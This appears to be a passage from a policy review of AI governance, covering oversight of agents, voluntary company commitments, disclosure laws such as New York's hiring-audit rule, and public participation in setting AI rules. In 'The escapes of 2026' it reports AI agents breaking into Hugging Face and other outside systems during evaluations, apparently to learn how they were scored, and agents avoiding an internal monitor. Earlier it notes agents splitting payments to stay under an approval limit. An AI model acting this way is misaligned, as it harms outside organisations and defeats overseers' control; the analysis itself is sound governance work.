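All of this assumes that a system waits for a person to review its decision before acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight were designed for classifiers that pass their output to a human. An AI agent may have sent a letter, changed a record and made a payment before anyone checks.

Suppose a caseworker now supervises 50 agents, each of which takes 20 significant actions an hour. That leaves 3.6 seconds for each action. If a proper check takes two minutes, the caseworker can check 30 of the 1,000 actions an hour. If 1 percent of actions are harmful and the caseworker recognises 40 percent of the harmful ones they check, random checks will catch about one harmful action in an eight-hour day and miss 79. A caseworker who recognised 80 percent would still catch only about two.

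The supervisor therefore must be selective. The office could require approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as closing an account. If only 20 of these occur an hour, one person can check them all. Agents might still bypass such a rule unintentionally. For example, a limit of €1,000 on unapproved payments would not stop ten payments of €900. The office could also use a second AI system to choose what the supervisor sees, but it should then keep some random checks, for the same reason as in the food-aid simulation.

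*Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how many error-free checks a type of action needs before a reviewer stops checking it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below q, the reviewer needs about 3/q checks in a row without an error. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 checks, or 100 hours of the caseworker's time. But the rule works only if the reviewer notices every error. A caseworker who notices 40 percent of them would need 7,500 checks. The count should also start again whenever the developer changes the model, which now happens so often that many offices would never finish.

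Agents also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If one agent misreads a letter, a second relies on its summary and a third stops the payment, a supervisor who sees only the last step has no obvious reason to object. Researchers have studied these hand-offs less than oversight in general. Of the sources that *VITAL* examined, 80 percent dealt with human interaction and governance and 35 percent with coordination between agents.

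The manager who decided that one caseworker could supervise 50 agents is probably best placed to prevent the error. Many countries limit how many small children one nursery worker may look after, and a regulator could similarly limit how many agents one person may supervise, with a lower limit where mistakes are harder to reverse. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support", which a court might read as including enough time, but it sets no such limit.

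## Do principles, promises and disclosure rules change what companies do?

A limit on how many agents one person may supervise would directly change how a company works. So far, companies have mostly accepted lighter obligations, such as endorsing a code of ethics, making public promises or publishing information about their systems. Researchers have studied all three, but they have usually had to measure what companies publish because they can see little of what companies do.

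### A code of ethics and 168 developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 situations.

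The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. About 84 percent of professionals made the right choice and stayed late, with or without the code, so it had little room to improve their decisions.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a true difference of ten percentage points would probably have looked like chance. The control group had heard about strong ethical standards, so the comparison shows only what the text of a code adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

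One side result is more encouraging. A situation in the questionnaire resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Perhaps the 19 already cared more about ethics, but students may also learn more from a case that cost a company billions of dollars than from a list of principles.

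### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, marking AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence each company had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

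The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The higher figure can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no company meeting all three requirements, the average could be at most 21 percent.

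Some of these scores are probably too harsh, since a company may guard its weights well but keep the details private because they would help a thief. Others are generous. The average for marking AI content was 92 percent, partly because companies whose AI doesn't generate audio or images passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

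The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Signing early might have pushed companies to do more, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Researchers would need scores from before the promises, or from similar companies that made none, to tell whether the promises had an effect.

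### The promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk. In extreme cases, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta and xAI later published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a framework and six without one, including Mistral. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.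 If those two count as failures, eight of the 20 eventual signatories did not keep the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish a framework.

The existing frameworks commit companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practices from across the 12 documents would score 54 percent, so a lack of known methods can't fully explain the low scores.

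Much of the weakness is in the wording. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and often don't say who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so their scores don't measure how closely companies follow them.

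### Self-reports and grades

The reports that organisations file under the G7's Hiroshima code have a similar limitation, because nobody verifies them. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, every organisation described several layers of safeguards in the first 19 reports. The organisations were less consistent about disclosing training data, and only a few large companies used technical tools to mark AI-generated content.

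Writing the reports had some effect inside organisations. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records that several participants found it clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. The participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it, but readers who can't compare reports can't reward good practice. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the organisations emphasise EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests that even their voluntary work depends partly on law.

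For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 4 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the category for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for all humanity, no company got more than a D+, and six failed.

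The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its experts chose their own weights, so the exact grades deserve less trust than the facts behind them. The most important fact is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

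A company gives up little by promising to stop while the dangerous model is years away, but keeping the promise becomes much harder just when it starts to matter. The Future of Life Institute found that, over the same period, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The deadlines probably led companies to write more, but didn't prevent them from weakening or dropping their promises to pause.

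### New York's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of making companies publish evidence about AI. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

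For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

This may not be mass disobedience, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no such tool, a situation the study calls "null compliance". At least one employer did change its conduct and stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, but that doesn't show that its human recruiters treat applicants more fairly.

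The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. That may be rational, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a bad result could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find, 116 in total. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If half of them were women, and the tool advanced 60 of the men and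 35 of the women, the ratio for all applicants would be 0.73.

The city hardly enforced the law. State auditors examined its enforcement up to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 in the same documents. When the auditors called the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to make most of the changes they recommended. New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against letting companies decide whether a law covers them, but weak evidence against enforced disclosure rules.

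### When disclosure changes conduct

Disclosure has worked better for greenhouse gases. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to research cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study had a comparison group, which the studies of AI promises lack, and it measured companies' emissions as well as what they wrote.

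Companies can count emissions in tonnes, so investors can compare one company or year with another. AI risk has no common unit, and companies choose which risks to mention. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment (AI with unintended goals). OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample.

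Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard list of risks, plus others relevant to their industry and role, and to explain what they are doing about each. This would make omissions visible but wouldn't show whether the safeguards work. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, warns that a company that discloses a lot isn't necessarily better governed than one that discloses nothing, because it may just face more scrutiny or employ better writers.

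The first filings under laws on frontier models have the same weakness. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and their risk summaries for internal models from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised overview of incidents is not due until 2027. Outsiders can therefore judge mainly the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it is too early for a before-and-after study like the British one.

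### The escapes of 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested companies' promises more severely than any scorecard had. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an investigation in August that found about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic said the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

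These four companies had the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, published that July, so a company can earn a relatively good grade and still be unable to contain its agents. The companies with failing grades aren't necessarily safer. The top four have more capable models and probably test them more, and a company with weak monitoring might never notice a break-in, let alone announce it.

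All four had also made the White House and Seoul promises, which committed them to look for dangerous abilities in their models. They were doing so when the agents got out. In that sense they kept their word, but the testing itself harmed other organisations. None of the 30 questions that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments covers containing a model during a test. The security commitment covers people stealing a model, not a model getting into other people's computers. Stelling and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that companies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped".

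In an assessment published in September, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. After another agent got online on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November it announced that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

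OpenAI did change its conduct, at some sacrifice, but the first pause didn't prevent the second escape. It is also hard to attribute the change to the promises of 2023 and 2024. By the time of the second pause, OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed, the European Commission was asking about the attack, and members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence. Any of these alone could have prompted that pause.

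Outside inspection is more likely to have made a difference. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They reported in October that the system hadn't covered reinforcement learning runs when they started, and that agents could avoid it in several ways. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It might have extended the monitoring anyway. The researchers could see what the company was doing, which nobody can do from a published framework, but only because OpenAI gave them access.

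### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

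The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. A company that tests dangerous models needs such rules because a leak could help attackers. But colleagues who don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong may tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI never intended that.

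California's whistleblower clause might not have helped the researchers, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Legislators could extend it to cover reports to approved outside evaluators and set rules on which secrets employees may share. Evaluators and employees would then know in advance what they could discuss.

### Ethics washing, or groundwork for law?

Some critics think companies adopt principles mainly to look responsible and to persuade governments that they don't need laws, a practice the critics call "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, as a member of the expert group that had just written the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including social scoring and systems that people can no longer understand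 or control. Industry representatives objected, according to Metzinger, and the final text listed only "critical concerns".

The usual reply is that principles help legislators write laws, by giving them a vocabulary and showing them what companies can do. For example, companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily and promised more of them in Seoul. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice later built on these frameworks. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar sequence in climate reporting. A task force recommended a common format in 2017, companies began to use it, and it later became part of mandatory standards.

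Metzinger's own example partly supports both sides. The EU banned social scoring, but the ban took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines, and the EU still has no general ban on systems that people can't understand or control. The guidelines may have made the law easier to write and may also have made it seem less urgent. We can't test either effect because we can't observe what the EU would have done without them.

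The White House commitments are just as hard to judge. Companies promised to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress has passed no law on building frontier models. This is consistent with the charge that voluntary commitments delay regulation, but Congress might well have passed no such law without them.

A company's lobbying is probably better evidence of its intentions than its principles are. A company that already means to keep a promise should lose little from a law that makes the promise binding, and the law would also restrain less careful rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. OpenAI, for instance, asked for a stronger SB 53 only after its own agents had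 attacked Hugging Face.

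## Whose values are at the centre, and who is left out?

A company could keep every promise it makes about AI and still serve only some of the people its systems affect. Critics argue that human-centred frameworks focus on individual users, that developers consult few of the people affected, that the rules neglect what people could gain from AI, and that the frameworks leave out animals and perhaps AI systems.

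### Users and society

The hospital's scan reader illustrates the complaint by Sigfrids and colleagues that policy papers treat citizens only as users. A user-centred review of it would check whether doctors can read its display and whether patients understand the results. It would probably miss what happens if every hospital in the country depends on one supplier, or if young radiologists never learn to read scans themselves. It would also miss the environmental harm from making the hardware, which Sigfrids and colleagues mention.

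A defender of the existing frameworks could reply that a court can tell whether a hospital violated one patient's rights, but not whether it served society well. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) offers a "society-centered" test that largely avoids this problem because it still depends on what a particular person can do. Gaikwad and colleagues ask four questions about any policy: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. They also distinguish a public agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke.

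North Carolina shows why that distinction matters. Gaikwad and colleagues read 31 documents from the state and interviewed nine members of the council that advises it on AI. State agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people the systems may affect. But the policy that requires notification also states that it creates no enforceable right, so a benefits claimant who isn't notified can't enforce the requirement. The claimant can still appeal against the decision in the ordinary way, but has little reason to question the AI's role without knowing it had one. The state's July 2026 roadmap recommends telling claimants by March 2027, but it is only advisory.

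Duties to notify people can also disappear quickly if they come from executive policy. In 2024, a US federal memorandum told agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept the AI inventories.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may win the public's trust before people have any way to challenge a decision, though they don't claim to have shown that this happens. One council member told them that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian", and another heard more from vendors than from constituents. The study has some of the same gap, because the researchers didn't interview residents.

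### Which people do developers consult?

In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) ask whom human-centred AI is centred on. Developers aren't representative of the population, and the people their systems affect often have no part in the design. For example, some child welfare agencies use AI to help decide where to place children. If developers leave caseworkers, foster families and young people out of the design, the decisions can harm the children. Mihalcea and colleagues want governments to favour research that communities help to lead, and to require regular audits of AI's social effects.

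Their paper states a position without new data, but Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) collected some for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders partly to give those outsiders more power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, most of whom answered about one specific system, and interviewed ten of the respondents.

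In the survey, 28 percent of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4 percent had involved the public in developing it. So at most about one in seven of those who reported affecting the public had involved it. Similarly, 32 percent said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11 percent had involved such people. Many more respondents, 58 percent, had involved typical users.

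Companies also tended to consult outsiders late, after deciding what to build. They mostly asked them to test prototypes or check that a product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with the people it would affect. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad publicity.

These percentages are rough because Kallina and colleagues recruited most respondents through a paid survey site and the rest through their own online networks. The interviewees probably cared more about participation than most of their colleagues, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

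If the maker of a benefits system consults only its users, it hears from caseworkers but not from the claimants who suffer from the errors. Companies can fairly say that they can't consult everyone and that users know most about a product's faults, but this is a poor defence for a benefits system, even though it is a good one for a spelling checker. Inviting claimants to test the form wouldn't help much if the office had already decided to automate its decisions. The Council of Europe's voluntary HUDERIA method would involve claimants earlier.

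### What people could gain

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, objects that AI rules are mainly about risk. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act listed six problems for the law to solve. Only one concerned benefits that society might miss, and the Commission described it in terms of Europe's competitiveness.

Fourie's alternative draws on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who judges policies by what people are actually able to do and become. Two patients may have the same legal right to a scan, but the one who lives four hours from the nearest radiologist has less real freedom to get it. Fourie divides freedom into capability, meaning the conditions that enable a person to act, such as health and education, and opportunity, meaning the options the outside world offers, such as decent work.

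Suppose a rural clinic without a radiologist starts using a scan reader that finds 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients. The clinic scans 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer. A risk assessment would record two missed cancers and 98 false alarms. An assessment of capabilities would also count the 18 cancers that the clinic would otherwise not have found. It would also cover whether those 18 people can reach and afford treatment, since a diagnosis alone does little for them.

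Fourie proposes that governments make such judgements through discussion. Officials and representatives of the other groups first set the rules. A wider group, including affected people who respond to an open invitation, then considers whether the system helps or hinders people in areas such as health, education and work. The starting list of areas comes from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The officials then decide and publish their reasons and any remaining disagreements. No outside expert may work for the system's developer.

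The best defence of risk-based law is that legislators can forbid a specific harm much more easily than they can require a benefit. Estimates of benefits also often come from the companies selling the system, which could use them to excuse harm. Fourie accepts that risk rules are necessary and wants to add to them. Fourie's approach seems most useful when a public body is deciding whether to buy a system, because the body should have to justify the purchase anyway. It is less useful for correcting international principles. The New Delhi declaration, for instance, is mostly about benefits and needs more on harm.

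### Animals

A framework can protect human rights, control and wellbeing and still allow great harm to animals. Suppose an AI system lets a farm keep twice as many chickens with the same staff. The farmer can override it, food gets cheaper, and the system violates no human rights, but the chickens may be much worse off. For reasons like this, the philosophers Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should cover animals.

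Policy texts barely cover non-human life. The EU expert group mentioned other living beings in its glossary, and Sigfrids and colleagues suggest that "planet-centricity" might be a better concept but do not develop it. The EU's Code of Practice lists non-human welfare among its examples of what a systemic risk could affect. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property and the environment, so an injury to a cow would probably count only as property damage.

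Legislators could answer that animal welfare law already applies to farms, whether or not they use AI. That is a good reason not to write a separate AI law for chickens, but only if the existing law is strong enough and inspectors can keep up with the changes AI makes possible. Adding a question about animals to impact assessments would take little effort and at least show inspectors where to look.

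### Personhood and welfare for AI

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration rejects legal personhood for AI and adds that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood". Some governments also reject legal personhood for AI. In 2024, for example, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI systems or animals as legal persons.

The practical case for this refusal is strong. A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. If the scan reader were a legal person and a court ordered it to pay a patient €1 million, the patient might get nothing, because the machine might have no money and its developer would not have to pay. An AI system with legal rights might also ask a court to stop people from switching it off.

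Some researchers argue for precaution about the welfare of AI systems. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will be conscious or have morally important interests in the near future, though it doesn't claim that any already are or do. It recommends that companies acknowledge the question, assess their models for relevant signs and prepare policies. Thomas Metzinger, who criticised the EU's ethics guidelines, had called for a stricter measure in 2021, a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

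The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because personhood and welfare are separate questions. Many countries protect cattle from cruelty without making them legal persons, and grant legal personhood to companies, which feel nothing. A legislature could refuse personhood to AI and still require developers to check for signs of suffering. The declaration's opposition to systems that would "deserve" personhood is also close to Metzinger's proposal. To avoid building such systems, developers would need to know which designs to rule out, and finding that out requires the research that Long, Sebo and colleagues recommend.

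The declaration is less helpful when it says that AI should not "claim experiences it lacks", because nobody can yet reliably tell which experiences a system lacks. A company could train its models to deny having any, but this would make the models' own statements even weaker evidence than they are now.

The hardest conflict is over shutdown, because a duty to switch a system off promptly could harm it if it had an interest in continuing to run. Developers can reduce this conflict, usually at little cost, by keeping a copy of the model's weights so that they could restart it later. Protecting people should still come first while the evidence about AI welfare is so uncertain.

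### Human rights as a common floor

People who disagree about values still need shared rules, and human rights law is the obvious place to start. More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so governments and courts don't have to invent a new set of values for AI. China, however, has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, focused on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It found British law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators, so some people harmed by AI can't get redress. It also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm.

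Companies have used human rights documents too. Anthropic's early principles for its Claude models drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes. But human rights leave many questions open, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, or whether it should give an opinion on a political dispute. At present, the developer usually decides these questions.

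### Letting the public write a model's rules

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and the model revises its answers to fit them. In further training, an AI system judges answers against the principles in place of human raters. Whoever writes the constitution therefore has considerable influence over how the model behaves.

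In 2023 Anthropic tried to share that influence through a project called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,000 demographically representative people to draft principles on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes its performance as equal or better.

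The experiment is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But it didn't give the public lasting control, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes the more technical objection that the project offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's views and made no use of established results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Methods that are all democratic in some sense can produce very different models. Suppose 100 people choose ten principles, and 60 of them support one set of ten while the other 40 support a completely different set. If the ten principles with the most votes win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the majority six and the minority four. A rule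 requiring support from both groups would select none.

OpenAI ran a newer trial in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

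That figure probably makes the rules look more popular than they are. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have matched the participants for reasons unrelated to the rules. All participants also had to read English. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories, subjects where public input matters most.

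The trial led OpenAI to change its rules. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. But it only consulted the participants, while its own staff made these decisions and didn't check the final proposals with them.

A single set of rules also hides disagreement. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep it visible in national AI models, using Denmark as an example. Each rule in the constitution would be labelled "settled", "contested" or "underdetermined". Settled rules would include commitments to human rights. Contested rules would have a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supported each and why. The model might then present several views, follow the main version by default or refer the matter to a person. Underdetermined rules would leave a question open until somebody uses the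 model in a particular setting.

Recording the losing view would help outsiders notice if the same group lost every time. But Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation. In the simulation, the process still worked when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held 75 percent of the seats on the decision-making committee. That is a demanding condition, and a real government would first have to agree on who has good intentions.

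### Citizens' assemblies

Public consultation can influence governments if officials commit to it in advance. Sigfrids and colleagues cite vTaiwan, a process that also used Polis. By 2018 it had covered 26 national issues, and more than 80 percent had led to government action. Iceland used online collaboration to draft a constitution in 2011, but the draft never became law.

A citizens' assembly involves fewer people for longer. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI in November 2025. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend. A weighted lottery then picked a group that resembled the population in age, sex, education and political views.

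The participants heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

Only 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered, and the lottery could correct only some of the bias in that group. People on the political right were 11.2 percent of those who answered the survey question about political views, but 8.1 percent of the final group. The organiser, the EPFL AI Center, also had an interest in the outcome. It belongs to a technical university, one of the university's professors gave the introductory talk, and one proposal asks for long-term research funding for institutions including EPFL. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, but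 people can't easily detect bias in the information they receive.

After the four days, participants had on average a more favourable view of AI. The proposals are not binding, and the organisers' February 2026 report lists no government decision that followed from them.

Other countries are considering assemblies. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar recommendation for a permanent British assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance. A government that set up an assembly could make it more than a consultation by promising to answer each proposal publicly by a fixed date.

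*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly to help set the speed of AI development. It argues that the United States and China would both gain from a shared slowdown, but each fears that the other would keep racing. Independent evaluators could check what companies do, and an assembly that belonged to neither government could be a witness both sides trust. The proposal depends on both governments letting their citizens take part freely, and neither would have to follow the assembly's advice.

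A citizens' assembly also shouldn't do the evaluators' work. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* notes that diagnosing a technical incident takes specialised knowledge, and that sharing the details with a large group may be dangerous. Citizens are better placed to decide how much risk of an AI escaping they would accept in return for faster medical research. Evaluators could then test whether a developer stays within that limit.
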